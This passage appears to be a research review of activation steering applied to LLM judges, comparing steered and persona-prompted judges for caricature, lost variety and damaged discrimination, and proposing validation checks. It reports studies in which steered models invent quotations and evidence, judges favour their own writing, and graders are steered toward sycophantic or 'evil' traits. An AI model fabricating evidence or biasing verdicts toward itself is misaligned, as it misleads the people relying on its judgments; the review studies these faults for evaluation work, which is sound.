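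The second ratio requires more than one score per essay. Researchers can get these scores by running the judge repeatedly, or they can read the probability it gives each possible score. A judge that always returns its most likely score shows no variation across repeated runs on the same essay, with or without steering.

### Why steering might exaggerate

Most political vectors come from members of Congress or from deliberately partisan text, so they may represent committed partisans better than ordinary voters. But a vector's direction is not extreme in itself, because researchers choose separately how far to move the model along it. The method doesn't identify which distance would match the average conservative.

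Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that as steering strength rises, most words become more likely up to a peak and then less likely, while only the words most strongly tied to the target keep becoming more likely. They saw the same pattern in real language models. A judge's scores could follow this pattern too. For example, a judge might give whole-number scores from 1 to 5 with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, and each unit of steering strength might double the odds of every score relative to the score just below it.

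| Strength | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 28% | 56% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 19% | 76% | 4.7 | 0.6 |

At strength 1, this judge nearly matches the conservative readers in the earlier example. At strength 3, the same vector produces a caricature. As the strength increases, the 4s that many moderate conservatives would give first become more common, then are replaced by 5s. At high enough strengths the output breaks down, as it did for Kim and colleagues, but the judge's ratings can be badly exaggerated well before that.

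In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B use survey profiles to predict how 5,141 Americans voted in 2020. To correct errors in the predicted vote shares of racial groups, they steered the model with a vector that separated White voters' profiles from other voters'. Steering changed 367 predictions, 315 of them toward Biden, and raised the predicted Democratic share in every group, including those where it was already too high. Stronger steering made the model predict the same candidate for almost everyone. This shows that strong steering can erase differences between voters, but because the vector was based on race rather than ideology, it doesn't show how a conservative vector would behave.

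A single vector also can't represent the diversity within a group, such as conservatives who weigh their values differently. Running the judge repeatedly doesn't help, since the vector pushes every run in the same direction. Steering toward several values separately, as Zheng and colleagues did, might help.

### Why it might not

The table of strengths also provides the best argument for steering. If strength 3 produces a caricature and strength 1 does not, researchers can lower the strength until the judge's average score matches the group's. Prompting gives only crude control, because researchers can ask for a "slightly", "fairly" or "very" conservative judge, but nobody knows in advance how much the scores will differ between those wordings.

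Tuning steering strength takes little data because it is a single number. With a standard deviation of 1.1, about 700 independent ratings would be enough to estimate a true shift of 0.8 to within 10%. Zheng and colleagues tune without human ratings. For each input, their method looks for a small steering adjustment that makes a probe assign a high probability to the value being present. This avoids needlessly strong steering, but a high probe score doesn't mean that the output matches human ratings, so the judge could still overshoot.

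A prompted judge's numerical scores, however, can also be tuned. If a persona prompt moves the mean from 3.0 to 4.7, multiplying the shift by 0.47 brings the mean back to 3.8. This correction takes almost no computation and works on closed models, but it also shrinks the spread from 0.3 to 0.14 and leaves the judge's written reasons as extreme as before. Gentler steering should moderate both the reasons and the score.

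Some evidence from text generation suggests that steering also preserves more variety than prompting does. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of making Gemma 2 9B write stories suited to a country. One was a line in the prompt such as "I live in Turkey", and the other was a steering vector computed from questions with and without such a line. The model wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, in five languages. Averaged over the languages, the similarity between stories was 0.331 with neither method, 0.372 with the added line and 0.338 with steering. A language model that compared the stories also rated the steered ones as less stereotyped and truer to the culture.

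But steering had a weaker effect than prompting. On two-option questions about topics such as local names and cities, it achieved only 16–65% of the prompt's gain in culturally appropriate answers, depending on the question set. A weaker intervention usually reduces variety less, whatever the method. To show that steering has a real advantage, Veselovsky and colleagues would have to compare stories that were equally local.

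### What partisan steering does to prose

Tam's study gives the most detailed examples of partisan exaggeration under steering. The steering direction came from 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam used these tweets to train a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance, but at layer 18, where Tam steered, the two parties' tweets were nearly two standard deviations apart.

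To see what this direction consists of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of narrower features. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five responded to recognisable partisan content, such as Republican attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration and censorship, or Democratic messages about voting rights. A sixth responded to heated rhetoric from either side. Because the direction consists partly of talking points, steering along it adds them, which is a likely source of caricature.

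Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues, with pushes of 15–30% of the activation's size. Steering reversed the stance of some completions. Medicare for All was "more equitable and effective" when Tam steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam steered right. In others, it mainly changed the partisan register. Bernie Sanders was "a champion of the working class" in one direction and "the radical left" in the other.

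The model also invented quotations from real people. At the weakest steering strength, the right-steered text on Medicare for All quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, predicting a tax increase of 20–30%. Tam could find no source for the statement. Left-steered texts attributed similar statements to Anthony Fauci and other public-health figures. The model generally quoted people whose known politics matched the direction of steering, which makes the inventions more believable.

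Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions with no political content. When asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. The city recommendations fit the earlier finding that caricature is worst on general, uncontroversial topics. A judge with the same fault might let party politics influence its verdict on a travel essay.

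These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because Tam prints completions for ten prompts and gives no rates. Tam also doesn't compare the completions with text by real partisans, which would be necessary to measure exaggeration. Some completions pair the partisan style with the wrong position. Steered left, the model had Barack Obama calling the expansion of the Supreme Court a "grave threat". Steered right, it called expansion a power grab by Trump and then defended a court of 13 justices as constitutional.

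Steering may not be the only cause of the fabrications. When Tam removed the partisan direction instead of amplifying it, the model still produced a false byline for the commentator Jonathan Turley. Given an unfinished sentence, the model may just continue it as a news article, with sources.

These results all come from text completion rather than judging. But a judge that explains itself before scoring also generates text, so the same fault could appear in its reasons. If steered toward right-wing views, it might mark down an essay on the minimum wage by citing a think-tank study that doesn't exist, or criticise the essay for a claim it never makes. The score would then depend on false evidence, while the reasons would look well supported.

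Researchers could check for invented details by listing every name, figure and quotation in the judge's reasons, looking for each in the essay, and verifying the rest from outside sources. Comparing the number of invented details from steered, prompted and unsteered judges would show how many steering adds. A judge that returns only a score can't invent quotations, but its scores can still be exaggerated.

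### How prompted judges compare

Steering can be worth using even if it produces caricature, since prompted judges do too. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models, of 4 to 70 billion parameters, as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. Their data contained 43,402 ratings of 7,210 emails, tweets and Reddit comments, along with each annotator's gender, age, race and education. The models rated each text on the annotators' five-point scale, with and without a profile such as "Black" or "woman" in the prompt.

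The researchers compared the judge's whole distribution of ratings with the group's. They took the probability the judge gave each of the five answers and calculated how much of that probability would have to move, and how many steps, for the two distributions to match. They divided this distance by four, the longest possible move, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match.

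In instruction-tuned models, averaged over the three tasks, the profiles brought judges closer to the real ratings of White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or at most a high-school education. They moved judges away from the ratings of Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. Similarity to Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.033 overall. On offensiveness it fell by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction, and for Black women it fell by 0.087. In base models, the profiles brought judges closer to the ratings of all these groups.

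The next table shows the shifts in offensiveness ratings for the instruction-tuned judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judges were faithful, the two columns would match.

| Group | Group's difference from all annotators | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

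The profile for Black annotators exaggerated the real difference by about 54%. The profile for women is a clearer stereotype, because women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the profile still made judges rate the comments as more offensive.

Much of what looks like fidelity or caricature is a calibration shift that happens to move ratings closer to people's or further away. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain which profiles brought the judges closer to their groups. The White profile overshot by about 44%, nearly as much as the Black one, but downward. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the further the judge moved from the group the profile was meant to represent (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the judges started far too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so almost any upward shift helped. Only 5 of the 11 politeness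 profiles moved the judges in their group's actual direction.

The prompted judges' answers also varied less than the human raters' did. One Reddit comment criticised men who pass laws about women's bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one found it very offensive and one chose the middle of the scale. When told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to establish much, but instruction-tuned judges usually concentrated their probability on one or two answers. Steering such a model may therefore do little to reduce the variety of its answers, which is already low.

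Other prompted models show both faults. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which tested models that score responses, found no evidence that demographic prompts reliably bring those scores closer to the named group's opinions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that prompted simulations of the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values, kept only 23–24% of the real standard deviation, slightly less than the 27% in the invented example above. Real partisans often disagree with one another, so the agreement that Civelli and colleagues found among judges with the same ideology might also be partly a loss of variety.

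To measure exaggeration in prompted vote predictions, Qi and colleagues compared the predicted differences between groups with the real ones. Given only a voter's gender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a gender gap 18 times the real one. With a fuller profile that included ideology and education, the gap was still 3.6 times the real one, and leaving gender out of that profile reduced it to 1.3 times. Differences between racial groups were about right with the full profile. A persona prompt that describes a person's beliefs may therefore caricature less than one that only names a group.

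The comparison by Occhipinti and colleagues includes no political groups. Party labels are more informative about opinions than race or gender is, so political profiles might shift judges' decisions more accurately than demographic ones. The high exaggeration scores for GPT-4's conservative persona are a reason to doubt this, but they measure exaggeration in written prose rather than judgments.

### A test for steered judges

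To find out whether a steered judge caricatures, researchers could collect ratings of 300 essays from conservative readers and from a cross-section of all readers. They would use 100 essays to set the steering strength and keep the other 200, on different topics, for the test. For each essay, the group's shift is the conservative average minus the average of all readers. The judge's shift is its steered score minus its unsteered one. The researchers then fit

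judge's shift = a + E × group's shift + error

E measures exaggeration. It is 1 for a faithful judge, above 1 for a caricature and below 1 for a judge that understates real differences. The constant a is the calibration shift. Because each shift is measured from its own baseline, a judge that was too harsh before steering doesn't count as a caricature for that reason alone.

The researchers would raise the strength until E reached 1 on the first set of essays, then estimate E again on the second. If E stayed near 1, the tuning would have carried over to new topics. If E were 0.5 on taxes and 2 on abortion, no single strength would suit the judge's whole task.

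Having too few readers per essay would make the estimate of E too low. If the group's true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 across essays and 20 conservatives rate each essay, noise in the conservatives' averages would lower the estimate by about a fifth, even if the average of all readers were exact. Tuning the steering until the estimate reached 1 would then exaggerate the shifts by about 25%. More readers per essay would reduce this bias, and a standard correction for measurement error could remove most of the rest.

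Steering could shift the average score by the right amount but change the scores of the wrong essays, so the test should also compare rankings. The steered judge's ranking of the 200 essays should be closer to the conservative readers' ranking than the unsteered judge's is. Realistically, it could agree with those readers only as closely as two random halves of them agree with each other. A persona prompt should go through the same test, with its shift rescaled on the first set of essays so that the steered judge isn't the only one to benefit from tuning.

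To check variety, the researchers would compare the standard deviation of the judge's scores on each essay with that of the readers' scores. If the judge's scores varied too little, they could run it at a range of steering strengths to simulate readers who are more or less conservative. That would restore the spread, but the simulated readers would differ only in how conservative they were overall. Any run that took a more conservative view of crime would also take a more conservative view of taxes, whereas some real conservatives care about only one of those issues.

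*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect caricature by checking whether answers to different questions correlate as they do among people. It compares persona prompts with fine-tuning on a small model, Phi-3, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including liberals and conservatives. Fine-tuning usually matched people's answers to individual questions more closely. Its answers often varied too much, while those from persona prompts varied too little, but for the political groups both methods produced too little variation.

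Neither method reproduced the human correlations between answers to different questions. The match with the human pattern was only 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.09 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the survey. These correlations were calculated from the averages of ten groups, so they show how opinions go together across groups, not within one. To test whether a conservative judge reproduces the correlations among conservatives, the researchers would need each conservative reader to rate many essays. They could then check whether readers who liked the essays on tax cuts also tended to like those on school prayer, and whether the judge's runs showed the same pattern.

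## What steering does to the quality of judgment

Steering can shift all of a judge's scores up or down (a calibration shift), and it can also make the judge worse at separating strong arguments from weak ones (a loss of discrimination). Adding a constant to the scores corrects the first problem but not the second. The second may also remain after the steering strength is lowered until the judge's average scores match those of real conservatives. Studies of steered models mostly report average scores or accuracy, and neither figure separates the two effects. None of the studies below steers a judge politically.

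### Stricter or worse

Suppose a judge labels posts as harmful or harmless, and people have already labelled the same posts. Let H be the share of harmful posts that the judge flags, and F the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, turns these shares into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The first number, d′, measures discrimination and is 0 for a judge that guesses. The second, c, is the judge's threshold, which is positive if the judge needs a lot of evidence before it flags a post and negative if it flags posts readily.

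| Judge | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy if half are harmful | Accuracy if one in ten is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Steered, now stricter | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Steered, now worse | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 | 65% | 65% |

The stricter judge distinguishes harmful posts from harmless ones as well as it did before steering, and a user could restore its old behaviour by raising its threshold. Changing the threshold would not restore the earlier performance of the judge in the bottom row, which would have to flag 53% of the harmless posts to catch 80% of the harmful ones again.

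Accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. When only one post in ten is harmful, the stricter judge's accuracy is almost as low as the damaged one's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about models that check other models' work, where accuracy can change because the checker detects errors better or because it reports them more readily. The average verdict isn't reliable either. If half the posts are harmful, the damaged judge flags 50% of all posts, the same share as the unsteered judge.

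These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless posts. If it varies more among harmful ones, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the judge's ability to tell the two apart stays the same. For example, if harmful posts average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5 and harmless posts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 reduces d′ from 1.67 to 1.33. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread, and notes that the AUC (here, the chance that a harmful post outscores a harmless one) requires no assumption about the distributions. For a judge that returns scores, the AUC is probably the better choice. Under equal spread, it would be 0.88 for both the unsteered judge and the stricter one, and 0.71 for the damaged one.

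### Steering that moves a threshold

Two studies apply this analysis to steered models, though neither has the models judge texts. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examine how models decide whether to act, for instance whether to call a software tool or answer directly. They trained a probe on each model's own yes and no answers, then steered the model along the probe's direction toward "yes". In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of requests that led to a tool call rose from 37% to 55%, and c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Across the five models in the main comparison, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points.

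Steering preserved discrimination here partly by design, because the researchers only considered strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. The result shows that such strengths exist. The effect was also less general than the five models suggest. Of 16 models tested, 11 moved significantly toward acting, but only four also passed both of the study's controls, one using random vectors and the other removing any overlap with traits such as refusal.

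Whether the shift helped depended on how the model judged before steering. Steering toward action lowered balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of case equally, in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength, balanced accuracy fell in only one combination. But adding a constant to the score of the answer token, chosen from the same 50 examples, worked as well as steering in 19 of the 20 combinations where they could try it, so there is little reason to steer if a vector only makes a judge stricter or more lenient.

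*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a model that rates photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings. Unsteered, the model flagged 27.0% of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. Adding a vector for fear, computed from unrelated emotional photographs, raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged to 75.7%, but the reported figures imply that the steered model also flagged about 10 of the 28 others. Neither a random vector of the same length nor a vector for happiness had a significant effect.

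The threshold c fell by 1.52, and discrimination, measured by d′, fell by 0.49, from 1.52 to 1.03. Zhou concludes that fear mainly moved the threshold, and these numbers support that. It is unclear whether fear also damaged discrimination, because the starting d′ of 1.52 depends on the unsteered model making no false alarms. With a single false alarm, the starting d′ would have been 1.03, and steering would have appeared to leave discrimination unchanged.

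Zhou also reproduced 94% of the effect by steering the model only while it described the photographs, before it made its decision. Much of the apparent change in threshold therefore came from different descriptions. A judge that writes its reasons before its verdict could behave similarly, so a change in c with a stable d′ doesn't prove that the judge read the texts as before.

### Graders with a personality

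Wu and Henriksson ran the largest experiment on steered judges, using short school answers. They built persona vectors for seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. They also subtracted each vector to get an opposite trait, such as good, empathetic or factual. Including the unsteered version, they had 15 graders for each of three models.

Each grader marked the same 4,500 answers to ten questions in science and English, for a total of about 202,500 gradings. Language models playing 15 kinds of student wrote the answers, some steered with the same vectors and others unsteered. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

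| Model | Unsteered average | Most lenient grader | Harshest grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | +0.029 (good) | −0.028 (impolite) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | +0.023 (optimistic) | −0.030 (humorous) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | +0.233 (good) | −0.101 (factual) |

In the Qwen models, no steering vector changed the average score by more than 0.03, or about a tenth of a point on a three-point question. In gpt-oss-20b, steering toward "good" raised the average by 0.7 points on the same scale. In all three models, steering toward evil or impoliteness made the grader harsher, and steering toward good or optimism made it more lenient.

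Wu and Henriksson say that the size of the shift depends on the model's architecture, since gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But they tested only one such model, and because they didn't rescale the vectors, it may simply have been steered more strongly.

Within each model, steering made the grader harsher or more lenient toward all types of student. In the earlier regression's terms, the vectors produced a calibration shift and little or no interaction. This is reassuring for a school, because no type of student is disadvantaged more than another, but a political judge needs the interaction, since steering should change its scores for some answers more than others. The experiment can't show whether political vectors would also shift all scores alike, because neither the traits nor the answers were political.

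The average shift in scores also can't show whether steering made the graders worse. Suppose four answers deserve 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. A grader that gives them 2, 1, 2 and 1 has the right average but can't tell good answers from bad ones. One that gives 0, 0, 1 and 2 is much too harsh on average but still ranks them almost perfectly. Steering could therefore do serious damage even if the average shifts by only 0.03, while a shift of 0.233 could be harmless once it is subtracted.

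Detecting damage to the graders' judgment requires knowing what mark each answer deserved, and no person had marked the simulated answers. The benchmark that supplied the questions also includes real students' answers with human marks, but the steered graders didn't mark those. GPT-5.2 graded simulated answers in a separate part of the study, so correlating its marks with each steered grader's would have been a rough substitute for a comparison with human marks.

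Wu and Henriksson recommend testing each grader on human-marked answers and adjusting or rejecting any whose average differs greatly from the unsteered grader's. Using human marks is good advice, but the test should also measure how well each grader ranks the answers. A large average shift isn't necessarily a reason to reject a political judge, because real conservatives may be harsher than the default judge on a given set of texts.

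In the part of the study on writing, steering Qwen3-4B toward "humorous" lowered the quality of its answers by 0.42 on the same scale. Steering toward each of the seven opposites, including "serious" and "factual", also lowered quality, so the cause is probably the disturbance from steering rather than the trait. The steered answers also contained contradictions and, like Tam's completions, invented evidence. Qwen3-32B showed no significant loss of quality, so a larger model may tolerate the same steering better.

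### Correcting a bias and losing good verdicts

Judges tend to prefer their own writing. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove this preference from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had to choose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5. Three stronger models from other families voted on which summary was better. The researchers used these votes to distinguish three kinds of verdict: wrong ones for Llama's own summary, right ones for its own, and right ones for GPT-3.5's.

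They built vectors by mean difference and by an optimisation method that searches for a vector producing the desired verdicts. They used each method both when the judge was told which summary was its own and when it wasn't. For comparison, they also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred answers, and a prompt warning the judge about the bias. The table shows how many verdicts of each kind changed.

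| Method | Wrong choice of own summary | Right choice of other summary | Right choice of own summary | Right verdicts in an invented set of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | – | 80 |
| DPO training | 49% | 8% | 11% | 82 |
| Mean difference, authorship shown | 97% | 20% | 93% | 54 |
| Mean difference, authorship hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% | 55 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 83% | 78% | 20 |
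| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% | 61 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the wrong verdicts, about twice as many as DPO, but all four also reversed many right ones. The last column shows the effect on a hypothetical judge that starts with 20 wrong choices of its own summary and 40 right verdicts of each kind. Only DPO improves this judge's overall accuracy.

The two mean-difference vectors reversed nearly all of the judge's choices of its own summary, right or wrong, so they seem mainly to have made it pick the other one. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation for these two vectors is that they made the judge's threshold for choosing its own text so high that almost nothing passed it. Weaker steering might have preserved more of the correct choices. The optimised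 vectors don't fit this explanation, because they also reversed at least half of the correct choices of the other summary.

The warning prompt corrected none of the wrong verdicts. According to the paper, it reversed 88% of the verdicts that correctly chose the other summary and all of those that correctly chose the judge's own. That is hard to believe, because the prompt would have to change only verdicts that were correct. The two figures may instead be the shares of verdicts that the prompt left unchanged.

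There is also a problem with the 97%, because it isn't clear that the vectors corrected the verdicts they changed. People who checked the three models' votes agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% in the cases labelled as bias. If those people always had to pick one summary, they sided with the supposedly biased judge in 56% of these cases. Reversing nearly all of its verdicts would then have lowered its agreement with people from 56% to about 44%.

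Using a vector to cancel a judge's liberal lean carries the same risk. The vector could stop the judge from preferring liberal essays even when they are better, and it would still look successful on a test that counted only undeserved preferences.

### Accuracy on moral questions and general knowledge

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured a model's accuracy at a range of steering strengths. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it chose between following and breaking a moral rule. Separate vectors represented attention to consequences, the emotional vividness of someone's suffering, and a close relationship with the person affected. They derived each vector from dilemmas with and without a sentence or phrase that supplied the relevant context. After adding a vector, they rescaled the activation to its original length.

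Each unit of steering strength changed the model's chance of choosing the rule-breaking option by about two percentage points. To look for side effects, the researchers tested the steered model on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and ETHICS, which covers moral judgment. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column averages the three ETHICS subtests whose results changed.

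| Vector | Strength | MMLU | ETHICS | ETHICS, three subtests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.8 | 65.5 | 75.9 |
| Consequences | −5 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| Consequences | −2 | 68.4 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Consequences | 2 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 76.1 |
| Consequences | 5 | 67.8 | 64.2 | 73.7 |
| Emotion | −5 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Emotion | −2 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 74.9 |
| Emotion | 2 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 75.0 |
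| Emotion | 5 | 66.9 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| Relationship | −5 | 65.7 | 64.9 | 74.9 |
| Relationship | −2 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 75.7 |
| Relationship | 2 | 68.5 | 65.6 | 76.0 |
| Relationship | 5 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 75.6 |

At a strength of 2 in either direction, the losses are small. Sauter and Schirmer put the overall loss at one to three percentage points, but this understates the damage to moral judgment at high strengths. Accuracy on the deontology and justice subtests stayed at 49.7% and 50.1% whatever the vector and strength. The model probably gave nearly every question in these subtests the same answer, so their scores couldn't reveal any harm from steering. Excluding them raises the largest loss on ETHICS from 4.0 to 6.6 points.

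Losses on single subtests were larger. Steering away from emotion at strength 5 lowered accuracy on commonsense moral judgments from 70.8% to 58.6%, while steering toward it raised accuracy slightly, to 72.0%. Accuracy on virtue judgments fell only when the model was steered toward emotion, from 86.8% to 78.3%. Because each subtest lost accuracy in only one steering direction, the losses look more like a shift in the model's decision threshold than general damage to its judgment, but confirming this would require the rates of false positives and false negatives.

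The model was answering questions, not evaluating other people's texts, and good results on such tests are weak evidence that it can judge well. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that ratings collapsed when a small set of components shared by several judging tasks was switched off. Yet in Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on three MMLU subjects fell by only two to five points. Steering is much milder than switching components off, but the result shows that a model can lose its ability to judge while keeping most of its knowledge.

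### Why contested tasks are the most exposed

In Wu and Henriksson's experiment, steering changed grades on English questions 2.5 to 3 times as much as on science questions. The effect could vary far more between individual questions. In Qwen3-4B, the most lenient and harshest steered graders differed by 0.338, a third of the scale, on a question about censorship, but by only 0.021 on one about transport across cell membranes. The model's overall average moved by less than 0.03, so averaging over ten questions hid most of the effect.

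Their explanation is that a science rubric leaves a grader little freedom because it lists the facts an answer must contain, while a question about censorship leaves open which evidence matters and what makes an argument good. Such questions probably also produce more close calls, which steering of the same strength reverses more often. Political essays have both features, which is why one would assign their judge a perspective.

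Damage to judgment is also harder to notice on these tasks. When people disagree about the right verdict, as they did with the supposedly biased choices of summaries, a judge whose verdicts have become more random may not look much worse than before. Steering is also meant to change some verdicts, so comparing the steered judge with the unsteered one doesn't show whether steering has made it worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

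Measuring discrimination separately for each side's essays helps. Suppose a judge flags essays that contain a serious error of fact or logic. Before steering, it flags 74% of the faulty essays and 26% of the sound ones on both sides, which gives a d′ of 1.29. After steering toward a conservative perspective, it might produce these results:

| Essays | Faulty essays flagged | Sound essays flagged | d′ | c |
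|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Conservative | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Both together | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Among essays on the same side, the judge still separates faulty essays from sound ones as well as before. It has become strict with liberal essays and lenient with conservative ones, so its threshold now depends on an essay's slant. A perspective requires this interaction. Pooling the essays makes the judge seem less able to tell faulty essays from sound ones. If d′ had fallen to 0.8 in both groups, the judge would have acquired a perspective and also lost some of that ability.

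A judge meant to predict how conservative readers will react may need this double standard, but one meant to check arguments for errors probably shouldn't have it. The error-checking judge could apply the perspective only to questions of value.

### Checks before using a steered judge

The most important check uses items that people have graded. Real essays scored by readers who hold the perspective can test whether the judge matches those readers (fidelity), and essays of known quality can test whether it distinguishes good work from bad (discrimination). An easy way to make essays of known quality is to plant an error, such as a false figure or a conclusion that doesn't follow, in copies of sound essays from each side. A judge of any political persuasion should usually prefer the original to the damaged copy.

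With 200 faulty and 200 sound essays, a d′ of 1.68 has a margin of error of about ±0.28. A sample of this size is enough to detect a drop to 0.77 but not a drop to 1.5. Detecting smaller losses requires more essays, and each side needs its own set.

Factual control items have a correct verdict that doesn't depend on politics. For example, the task could be to identify which of two summaries misstates an article, or to check whether an essay gives the right year for a law. Steering should not change the judge's verdicts on these items. The items should use the same format as the real task, since a test such as MMLU may miss damage to judging. If a judge is steered toward several values, users would have to repeat the check for each vector and for the combination, because steering toward one value can affect others.

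Random vectors show how much any push of that size lowers the quality of judgment. If five random vectors of the same length lower d′ by 0.05 and the political one lowers it by 0.3, most of the loss comes from what the political vector represents. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two stricter controls: a vector computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a vector matched to the real one by how much it changes the model's output on unrelated text. The real vectors changed the intended behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, much more than any of the controls did.

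Reversing the answer labels is easy and can expose a different fault, in which the vector steers the judge toward a label rather than a verdict. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering with five random vectors under several ways of labelling the answers. Steering had an average standardised effect of 4.9 beyond the random vectors with the original labels, and zero with the labels reversed. Anyone testing a judge that answers "A" for acceptable and "B" for unacceptable should therefore repeat the test with the letters swapped.

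Users should run all of these checks at several strengths in both directions, starting near zero, and count invalid verdicts at each one, because a strength that works in one model may make another's output unusable. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), which steered models to be more or less sycophantic, Mistral 7B wrote mostly usable answers at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5. At −6, and at 6 or above, at least 80% of its answers were repetitive or nearly empty. Xu and colleagues required at least 93% of outputs to be valid scores, which would rule out such settings but not a judge that returns valid scores at random.

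The steering strength also needs testing on items that were not used to choose it. Raj tested seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then repeated the measurements on new questions. The behavioural effects on the new questions correlated strongly with the original ones (rank correlation 0.945). But with a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five.

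A setting passed the one-point limit only if the whole confidence interval for its loss stayed within that limit, so the low figure doesn't mean that most settings lost more than one point. If steering changes 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions, the interval extends about one point in each direction, and even a harmless setting would fail about half the time. Settings that passed could still lower performance on tests outside the three benchmarks. A three-point limit is more realistic for most users if the test items resemble the texts the judge will see.
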